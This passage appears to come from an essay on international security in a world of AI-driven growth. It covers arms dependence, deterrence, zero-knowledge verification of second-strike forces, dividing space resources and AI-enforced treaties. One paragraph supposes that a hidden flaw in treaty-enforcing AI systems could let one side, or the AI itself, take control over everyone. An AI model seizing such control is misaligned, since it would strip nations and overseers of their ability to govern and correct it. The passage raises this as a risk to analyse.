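A weaker country might also buy weapons from one leader to resist another. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with modern rifles from Europe. Rifles stayed useful for decades, but weapons from a fast-growing economy might be obsolete within months. A country that depended on constant new deliveries would have to do much of what its supplier wanted.

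A country's own nuclear weapons would offer more independence for as long as the leading powers could not neutralise them, but only a few countries have any. The others might still be able to defend themselves if they prepared in time. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, a sufficiently dense defence can stop even a much larger attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about cybersecurity, where defenders gain an advantage at high levels of investment, but only organisations that actually invest benefit from it.

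International norms might also protect countries from conquest. Kaufman and colleagues cite Robert Jackson's view that acceptance of national self-determination was critical to the end of European colonial rule. But the colonies also resisted strongly, and robot soldiers might overcome such resistance more easily. Norms depend on other countries being willing to enforce them, so they are least reliable when the conqueror is a leading power. In 1991 a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but no country went to war with Russia to reverse its annexation of Crimea in 2014.

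### What a lasting settlement would require

#### Deterrence

The simplest outcome would be mutual deterrence with more advanced weapons. Each leading power would need forces that could survive an attack, and would have to replace them before the other's technology made them obsolete. This would become easier near the growth ceiling, where there would be fewer surprises. Each government would have to believe that the other could retaliate, but neither would need to trust the other.

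Assadi notes that the United States might be unable to prove it has a second-strike capability without revealing information that would help an enemy destroy it. He suggests that cryptographic methods might help, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could show that a secret list contains 50 submarine positions, but inspectors or sensors would still have to confirm that the submarines exist.

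#### Dividing new resources

The leaders could also agree on how to share resources that nobody yet owns. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic. The two kingdoms largely avoided fighting over the Americas for generations, though Portuguese settlers eventually moved far beyond the line. The treaty gave no share to England, France or the Netherlands, which ignored it, and the people already living on the land had no say in it.

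A similar division of sunlight in space would need boundaries that each side could check, and enough strength on both sides to punish a violation. If energy limited growth, an equal split would give both powers the same ceiling, while a split in proportion to their output could make a temporary lead permanent. The powers could agree most easily before either knew which would lead.

#### Binding agreements and mergers

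No court can force sovereign states to keep their promises, but Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might give states a way to bind themselves. In one of the hopeful scenarios in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, rival powers stay evenly matched until they sign a treaty, which AI systems then enforce. Each side can verify that these systems will comply with the treaty. The powers would have to inspect the systems thoroughly, make sure that nobody was hiding another one, and give the approved systems enough control over weapons and factories to stop a violation. A hidden flaw in those systems could then give one side, or the AI itself, control over everyone.

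Agreements this strong begin to resemble a common government. Assadi notes that it is unclear whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. Small republics have often joined together for protection against empires. According to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work Kaufman and colleagues discuss, such confederations let members combine their strength, but those that keep their independence can still leave the work to others.

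Two fast-growing powers could also merge. They would have to agree on who commanded the armed forces and how to divide the wealth, and each would need some assurance that the other could not take over the joint government. Equal strength would help, since neither could dictate the terms. But a merger would remove the rivalry that had given other countries some protection. The combined state might be strong enough to conquer all of them, even if neither power could have done so alone.
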